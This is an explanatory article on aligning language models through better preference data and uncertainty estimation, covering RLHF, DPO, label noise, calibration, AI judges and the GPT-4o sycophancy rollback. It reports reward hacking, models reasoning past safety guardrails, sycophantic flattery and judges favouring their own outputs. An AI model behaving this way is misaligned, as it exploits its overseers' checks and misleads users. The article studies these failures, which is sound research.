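# Training Data Quality and Uncertainty Estimation as Routes to Aligned Language Models

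## Why try to align language models through their data and their uncertainty?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train these models to predict text, mostly from the web. A model with only this training often makes up facts or ignores instructions, because continuing a web page is a different task from helping a user. AI alignment is the research field that works on this problem. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do.

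Much of the effort in alignment research has gone into training algorithms. Two other lines of work leave the algorithm mostly unchanged. One improves the data that models learn from, especially the records of which answers people prefer. The other estimates how confident a model, or the scoring system that trains it, should be, so that the system can hold back where it is likely to be wrong.

### From raw text to a trained assistant

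In one conversation from a public dataset of human preferences released by the AI company Anthropic, a user who has been asking for date ideas says that board games are a great idea and asks whether there are any others the assistant would recommend. In reply A, the assistant is enthusiastic about board games and offers to design a custom one. In reply B, it suggests dancing, the beach, a long walk or cooking together.

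The first stage is pretraining, or next-token prediction on a huge corpus. Nothing at this stage marks A or B as the better reply. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Developers want a model to be aware of it, but certainly not to assert it half of the time. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose data and intermediate checkpoints are public, were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Next came midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then a stage on long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days in total, and everything afterwards, called post-training, took about nine.

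Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. For the dating question, someone writes a good reply, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential OpenAI paper, used about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors for this step. Datasets have since grown. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs of replies for the preference stage after it.

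Those pairs come from preference labelling. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and a person or another model judges which are better. The method appeals largely because judging replies is often easier than writing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank four to nine replies per prompt, and ranking nine replies yields 36 pairs. Each record in the preference data holds a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a dispreferred reply $y_l$. In the dating conversation, the annotator preferred A, so A is $y_w$.

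A reward model then turns the pairs into a score. It reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ that stands in for human judgement. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the sigmoid of the reward of $y$ minus the reward of $y'$. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. For the dating pair, this pushes A's reward above B's.

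The formula can't distinguish near-indifference from firm disagreement. If 60% of annotators pick A, the reward model learns a slightly higher score for A, whether everyone finds the replies nearly equal or six people in ten firmly want A and the other four firmly want B. Disagreement is common. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) completes the process. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes $\pi_\theta$, generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The objective is

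$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own replies. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. For a single reply the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ a reply that is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.3 points of reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the replies and stops the policy from drifting away from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Without it, training is prone to reward hacking, where the policy gains a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors. One can read the KL penalty as a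 crude uncertainty estimate in which distance from familiar text indicates a less reliable score.

How much damage can a wrong score do? The policy that solves the RLHF objective exactly is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to write B as A, and the reward model puts A one point ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential multiplies the odds of A by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, and the optimal policy writes A about 11,000 times as often as B. Real training runs stop well short of the exact optimum. Still, a score that expressed a 73% preference has become a near certainty in behaviour.

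Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible reply, but it is identical for both replies to one prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference model:

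$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred replies relative to dispreferred ones. The loss gradient weights each pair in proportion to how badly the policy currently orders it, and Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. However, a sensible model typically orders a mislabelled pair against its label, so that pair gets more weight than a correctly labelled one that the model already gets right.

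Developers combine these steps in different ways. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, reports that the open model OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, also open, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. OLMo 2's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, as it can for a sum or a piece of code. No program can check which reply gives better dating advice, so human or AI judgement still sets the target for questions like that.

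### The case for working on the data

Reply A is a poor answer, and the label is probably a mistake. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reread the conversation and judged the rejected reply clearly better, since it at least offers other things to do. (The conversation is one example from an annotation study in which they sorted the ways that such labels go wrong.)

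Yeh and colleagues divide alignment research into algorithm-centric and data-centric work. Algorithm-centric work designs reward models and optimisation methods, and typically addresses reward hacking, robustness and how to aggregate diverse preferences. Data-centric work examines whether the feedback is reliable and represents the people it should. They argue for data-centric work on the grounds that RLHF, DPO and their many variants assume that the labels reflect what people truly prefer. Where that assumption fails, a well-designed algorithm can still produce a badly aligned model, because it fits the wrong target. In the equations above, for example, the loss for the dating pair falls as the model ranks A more firmly over B, and nothing in the loss reflects that B was better.

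Other pairs can partly correct a wrong label. If annotators err at random, thousands of correct labels on similar prompts will outweigh a mistake, and the reward model may well score B higher despite the label. But if the errors are systematic, for example because annotators regularly favour an enthusiastic tone over a relevant answer, more data of the same kind will reinforce that preference. The strength of the data-centric case therefore depends a good deal on how much of the error is systematic, which is an empirical question.

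Aligning a model through its data also depends on telling error from disagreement. Label noise, in the strict sense, means labels that do not reflect what the annotator would prefer on reflection. Yeh and colleagues describe a pair of replies about San Diego, one recommending Legoland and the zoo and the other recommending shops and craft beer. People will choose differently between them, and nobody is mistaken. A cleaning procedure that discards such pairs as noise would make the data less representative of people's preferences.

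The division between data and algorithms is not sharp. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators mark both replies as bad. This changes data collection, but the Bradley-Terry loss cannot accommodate such a label, so the algorithm must change too.

Feedback is only one of the datasets used in training. *A Data-Centric Approach to AI Adaptation and Alignment* (Bach, 2026) describes risks that arise from mismatches between training stages. Models can be more likely to answer harmful requests in languages with less data, such as Swahili or Scots Gaelic, when their safety training is inadequate. In another case, models that had learned to reason about mathematics used the same skill to reason their way out of their safety guardrails. Finding either failure requires knowing what the other stages contained, because checking a single dataset for wrong labels would not reveal it.

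Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that nearly all current alignment techniques, from SFT to DPO, work by shaping the distribution of data the model is trained on. This data shapes the representations and algorithms that form inside the model during training, which determine how it behaves in situations that training did not cover. Many different internal structures can fit the same data equally well, so two models trained on the same data, even clean data, can have identical training scores and behave differently once deployed.

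They go further and argue that training may miss the intended behaviour even if the data specifies it perfectly. Their tool is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that treats learning in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Imagine two solutions. Solution $v$ is aligned and complex, with all the exceptions and edge cases that human values require. Solution $u$ is a simpler shortcut that fits the data slightly worse. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the log-odds of landing on the shortcut are approximately

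$$\log\frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n \;-\; (\ell_u - \ell_v)\,n$$

where $\ell$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ measures the effective complexity of a solution. The first term rewards simplicity and grows slowly. The second rewards accuracy and grows in proportion to the data, so it wins eventually. "Eventually" can be a long time. With a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.001 per example, the shortcut stays ahead until about 117,000 examples. No label in this scenario is wrong.

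The theorem may not carry over to neural networks, because it concerns Bayesian learning and developers train networks by gradient descent. To connect the two, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025), in which transformers learning linear regression approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. However, the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised its data. The result therefore supports the claim that training favours simpler solutions early on, but it does not show whether those solutions tend to be misaligned.

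Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections to their programme. The first is that trial and error has worked well so far. They reply that it also worked for steam engines until engineers pushed pressures and temperatures high enough for boilers to kill people, and thermodynamics became necessary. The analogy does not show how close AI is to that point. The second objection is that nobody will ever understand how data shapes a large network. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large models, but concede that the degree of understanding that safety requires may be out of reach.

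The data-centric case rests on some assumptions that its advocates do not always state. There must be a preference for the label to capture. Somebody must be able to recognise better data, which becomes harder as tasks outgrow the annotators' abilities. Improvements in the data must carry over to the behaviour that matters, including behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. It is also unclear whose preferences to collect. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Shallow Review's *Data quality for alignment*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that 20 to 50 full-time staff work on this agenda and classes its target as the average case. That classification seems right, because better labels should improve typical behaviour but offer no guarantee about a model that behaves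 well in training and has learned something other than what was intended.

### The case for estimating uncertainty

In the dating question, "any others" might mean other activities or other board games, an ambiguity that neither reply mentions. A model could be trained on everything ever written about dating and still be unable to determine which the user meant. If the user instead asks whether a particular museum opens on Mondays, the model may be just as uncertain, but this time because it lacks a fact that it could look up.

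Uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the question itself and more data does not remove it, or epistemic, meaning that it comes from the model's limited knowledge and the right data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds both times, but a dictionary would settle only the question about *kichwa*. The distinction matters mainly when the system can refuse, wait or gather information instead of having to answer.

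A common way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty uses several plausible models, such as an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The average entropy of the individual models counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which reflects disagreement between the models, counts as epistemic. For example, if two models both give a coin a 50% probability of landing heads, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of heads and the other of tails, the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

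The split between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty has critics. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in conversational agents, shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict when two models contradict each other. A measure based on disagreement puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum, while one that counts how many models remain plausible puts it close to zero, since only two are left. The paper also reports experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty correlated at between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they captured much the same thing. Conversation blurs the line further, because a model that can ask what a user means by "any others" can resolve uncertainty that would be irreducible if it had to answer at once. The distinction remains useful for thinking about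 what a system should do next, but claims to have measured the two cleanly deserve caution.

Estimating uncertainty is useful because a system with a good estimate of where its knowledge runs out does not have to guess. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) builds this into a definition of alignment that asks a model to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty and to abstain or seek clarification when its predicted outcomes vary widely in meaning. The need is greater for agents, which carry out many steps with tools. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can make confident, irreversible mistakes early, before any check on the final output could catch them. Uncertainty estimates would also help in training, because a reward model that could flag the replies it has no basis for scoring would give the policy less to exploit.

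An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is right, and the standard test is calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) motivates calibration with the example of a diagnostic system that should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low, which works only if its confidence reflects how likely it is to be correct. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. In the paper's comparison of two image classifiers, the newer network was more accurate than the older one but much more overconfident.

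Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the gap. One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, a gap of 0.30 between confidence and accuracy. It gives the other ten at 60% confidence and also gets six right, a gap of zero. Each confidence level forms a bin with half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$.

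A model can get a low ECE without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If the same model had said 60% every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score is harder to lower this way. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over answers, and lower is better. The twenty answers above score 0.285. Saying 60% throughout would improve this only to 0.24, whereas a model that gave 100% to its twelve correct answers and 0% to its eight wrong ones would score zero. Researchers often report both measures, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) does to check that its findings do not depend on the choice of ECE.

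Both measures score one answer at a time, which limits their use for agents. For example, an agent could be 90% confident at every step of a ten-step task and be right 90% of the time at each step. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole task about 35% of the time. If they all fall in the same 10% of runs, it succeeds 90% of the time. In both cases, its confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. Lin and colleagues prove that, in general, calibration at each step does not determine how often the whole task succeeds. In their tests on four models, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

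The case for uncertainty, then, assumes that some usable signal of ignorance exists and that somebody acts on it. The signal may be missing where it would help most. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists as an open problem the "unknown unknowns", cases where nothing in the model's internal state reflects its ignorance, often because the input is unlike anything in training. Consistently wrong data causes a similar problem. Five reward models trained on labels that all favour enthusiasm over relevance will agree that the more enthusiastic reply is better. Disagreement between the models can reveal where data is thin, but it gives no warning where data is plentiful and wrong, a problem that only better data can fix.

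Calibration also doesn't show what a system is trying to achieve. Ouyang and colleagues faced a similar problem when evaluating honesty. They couldn't compare a model's statements with its beliefs because they had no way to identify those beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true. A model's purpose is no easier to identify. An AI sales assistant that learned in training to push unsuitable loans could state every fact about a loan correctly and report its confidence accurately. Its estimate of how likely a customer is to sign could also be well calibrated, and improving that estimate would only make it better at selling the loan.

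## How reliable are the human and AI judgements used as training data?

The dating conversation comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, half of them for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. To check the labels, Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs at random, 80 from each half, and had three members of their lab label them again. The original annotators had to pick one reply, but the relabellers could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The new labels were decided by majority vote.

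The majority of the three annotators preferred the originally rejected reply in 25% of the pairs and called both replies bad in another 25%. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Ordinary disagreement also reverses labels, so these figures don't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong. When the relabellers picked a winner, they reversed at least a third of HH-RLHF's original choices, which seems somewhat worse than the 27% disagreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers. But with a sample of 160, the 25% figure has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the three relabellers are colleagues who all work on RLHF, so they may share tastes that the original annotators did not.

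### Mistakes, disagreement and forced choices

Yeh and colleagues then reviewed the relabellers' notes on the troublesome pairs and identified six sources of unreliability. They report each source's share separately for pairs on which the relabellers disagreed and pairs on which they agreed that both replies were bad.

| Source of unreliability | Low-agreement pairs | Pairs with two bad replies |
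|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the annotator | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question with too little context | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both replies | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both replies | 4% | 36% |

The right-hand column describes about 40 pairs, so its 39% is about 16 pairs. In one of them, a user who plans to rob a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night. The preferred reply warns that neighbours may be more likely to spot a burglar at night and suggests going when the owners are away. The rejected reply says the plan is worth a try if the user keeps quiet. Both replies help with the burglary, so an annotator who had to pick the more harmless one could do little but guess, and the reward model learned to score one above the other.

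Outright mistakes make up only 2% of the low-agreement pairs, but this doesn't show that they are rare overall. Three careful readers will tend to agree that a plainly wrong label is wrong, so the mistakes should be mostly among the reversed labels, for which Yeh and colleagues give no breakdown.

Mistakes are also harder to distinguish from disagreements than the table suggests. Yeh and colleagues illustrate different criteria with a user who wants a program to read books aloud and says that most of the books are in the epub format. The preferred reply asks about budget and format, while the rejected one names two programs and breaks off mid-sentence. Yeh and colleagues read this as a choice between precision and speed, but the label could equally be a mistake, since the user had just stated the format.

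*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a narrower definition of label error. Its annotators grade each reply as well as ranking the pair, and a label counts as an error only if it is self-contradictory, for instance when the preferred reply has the lower grade. Nobody has to decide which reply is really better to apply this rule. But it would not flag the dating pair if the annotator had also graded the board-game reply highly.

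A label may also reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes people have a preference about each reply, that the labelling task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Work on diverse values has mostly challenged the third assumption. The burglary pair violates the first, so hiring more annotators would only add guesses.

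Estimates of the total noise vary accordingly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it anywhere from minor to nearly 50% across public preference datasets. The highest estimates probably count some real disagreement as error, because two-option labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, and a dataset close to that level would be almost useless for training. Methods that remove or correct bad labels also need a rule for telling a mistake from a minority view.

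### How one reward model averages over different criteria

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include who the annotator is, which criterion they apply and how tired they are. A reward model assigns one score per reply, so it has to average over all of this somehow. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

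$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of replies, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. A reply scores highly if, on average, a large share of annotators prefer it to each of the other replies.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked shed. Sixty per cent of the annotators judge by helpfulness and rank full instructions first, then a short explanation with advice to call a locksmith, then a refusal. The other 40% judge by harmlessness and rank the three in reverse. The full instructions win 60% of their comparisons, the short explanation 50% and the refusal 40%, so the reward model scores the full instructions highest.

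The ranking changes if the comparisons also include a misspelt copy of the short explanation, which everyone ranks just below the original. The full instructions still win 60% of comparisons against each of the other replies. The short explanation wins 40% against the instructions, 60% against the refusal and 100% against its misspelt copy. Its average of 67% now gives it the highest reward, although no annotator's preferences have changed and 60% still prefer the full instructions to the short explanation. Neither the two groups of annotators nor the developer chose this way of settling the disagreement.

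The theorem assumes unlimited data in which annotators compare all pairs equally often, and a reward function that can take any value. Real datasets contain only a few replies per prompt, and the reward model estimates the rest from similar prompts, so the exact Borda ranking is an idealisation.

Comparisons also omit how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose one unit of benefit from hearing about the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it helps by an average of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units. But the labels record only that 80% prefer other content, so the reward model scores other content higher by $\log 4$, about 1.4 points. With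 $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal RLHF policy then multiplies the odds against mentioning the grant by $4^{10}$, or about a million.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They do not claim that average benefit is always the right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every reply, as careless slips might. Problems arise when differences between people affect some replies more than others.

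Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, a reply $a$ has a mean score $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and the probability that it beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of one point gives 92% if both spreads are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. A reply that divides annotators can thus have a high mean and a wide spread. Since unlimited data would not shrink this spread, it is closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty.

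Some labels in the HH-RLHF dataset are about helpfulness and others are about harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no information about which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often reward models scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving. A standard model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time but was no better than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful. The model trained on both scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time.

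Replacing the single score with a distribution did not help by itself. The version that spreads each reply's score over a fixed set of values ranked the harmful reply higher 32% of the time when it used average scores. When it used the first percentile of each reply's scores, a very pessimistic estimate, the rate fell to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The version that gives each reply a mean and a spread improved less, from 31% to 20%. These tests compare scores on fixed pairs of replies, so they do not show how a chatbot trained on such scores would behave.

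### Who gives the feedback, and by what rules?

The shares in the Borda count depend on who the annotators are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed their backgrounds and values, and had them hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though they were encouraged to raise contentious ones, and rated up to four opening replies on a scale from 1 to 100. Because each rating is linked to a profile, researchers can work out how the results would have differed with other raters.

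Model rankings often change depending on whose judgements are counted. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 drops four places when only people in the United States are counted, a small Llama model drops seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B gains seven in Africa. Chance also affects the rankings. Scores from random samples of 100 people, more than twice the number of contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study, were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

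Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a panel choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, the models picked by panels of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole at least as well as those picked by representative panels, but left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this. The most popular model was people's first choice 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance among four replies but short of a majority.

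PRISM is broader than earlier datasets but is not representative of the world. Its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only the British and American samples, of 300 people each, match census quotas, according to the follow-up study *PRISM-X* (2026).

Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators would have to interpret what "better" means. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges in court, who need some latitude because legal principles conflict. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide which reply each principle favoured, if any, in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, where an annotator has to decide which principle takes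 priority. When at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it, the annotator should have had nothing to decide, yet the human labels favoured the other reply in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests describing them instead as cases where people misread or ignored the principles. Both descriptions seem a little unfair to the annotators. Buyl and colleagues chose the 21 principles after the labelling was done, and neither dataset came with a full list of its own, so an annotator could follow every instruction and still contradict the consensus.

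The consensus depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In HH-RLHF, two models from other companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, contradicted the consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases, far less often than people did. This may mean that the consensus is more than a quirk of GPT-4o, or that AI models share tendencies that people don't.

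Some of the annotators' priorities were also lost in training. Reward models fine-tuned on the HH-RLHF labels ordered 14–21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. The language models that Buyl and colleagues then trained with these reward models ordered 44% and 71% of the pairs differently, and were no closer to the annotators than before that training. Buyl and colleagues measured a language model's priorities by asking it which of two replies was better, a task that small models may do badly. One small model, Llama-3 8B, contradicted the consensus about two-thirds of the time, more often than random guessing would, so the test may have measured something other than its priorities.

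### Labels from AI judges

A growing share of feedback comes from LLM judges, language models that assess another model's output against written criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that they are cheaper and faster than human graders. They can also apply the same criteria to every pair of outputs, but they can be very consistent without being right. The same paper cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

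Auditors test for bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested AI judges that assess both images and text. In one test it reversed the order of two replies, and in another it compared a reply with a longer version that had the same meaning. Many judges changed their verdict with the order, and the extra length swayed them even more. They also tended to score their own outputs higher. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives ranges of 5–15% for position bias, 10–20% for length bias and 10–25% for self-preference, but these are "reported or expected" figures, not new measurements.

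A simple way to correct position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the replies, and count a changed verdict as a tie. Length bias is harder to correct. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's. Self-preference is difficult even to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may favour its own reply because that reply is better. According to *PromptOps* (2026), using a more capable judge does not eliminate these problems.

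*PromptOps* also recommends comparing how well a judge agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. Three tests allow this comparison. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a reply violated a specific rule. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked 288 participants to compare arguments. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared research ideas and allowed ties, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges.

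| Test | Judge and people agree | People agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 72.0% (with the majority vote) | 56.0% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | 63.7% and 65.0% | 44.0% |

AI judges seem to do about as well as people on a narrow question and better on open-ended ones. Part of that lead comes from how researchers measure it. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) cautions that a majority vote filters out individual noise, so agreement with a majority can't be compared with agreement between two individuals. Suppose each annotator independently gives the more common answer 75% of the time. Two annotators then agree 62.5% of the time, but a judge that always gives the more common answer matches the majority of three annotators 84% of the time.

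Results also vary from judge to judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts in 75.3% of cases, while Claude-4-Sonnet did so in 50.0%. All three judges tested were stricter than the experts, agreeing only 22–49% of the time when the experts said an answer satisfied a rubric item. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and placed 27 in its top tier, including some fairly old open models.

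For training, the more serious concern is that AI judges make the same errors. The two judges in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time, far more often than either agreed with people, although most of their disagreements with people involved ties rather than opposite choices. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, found that five of its eight judges agreed closely with one another. A majority vote of all eight was still less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences. Extra labels do not average out an error that the judges share, so a hundred thousand labels from judges that favour long replies will teach the policy to write long replies.

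### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Feedback from real users requires neither hired annotators nor AI judges, and it comes from the people the model is meant to serve. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

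OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". It presents the longer account as an early assessment and has not isolated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

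People who pressed thumbs-up presumably did like the reply, so the ratings were not mislabelled in any obvious sense. But they were rating whether the reply pleased them at that moment, and training used those ratings as evidence that the reply was good for them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so it went ahead with the launch. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were a poor way to discover that the ratings were rewarding the wrong behaviour.

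## Does cleaning or selecting fine-tuning data make models better aligned?

*LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, on only 1,000 prompts and replies. The researchers chose varied prompts, taking some from question-and-answer forums and writing others themselves, and used replies that all had the style of a helpful assistant. According to an expert answer reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024), people rated the resulting model's replies as equal to or better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 43% of cases.

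*LIMA* explains this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a developer could write a small dataset by hand, check every line and avoid unreliable labels.

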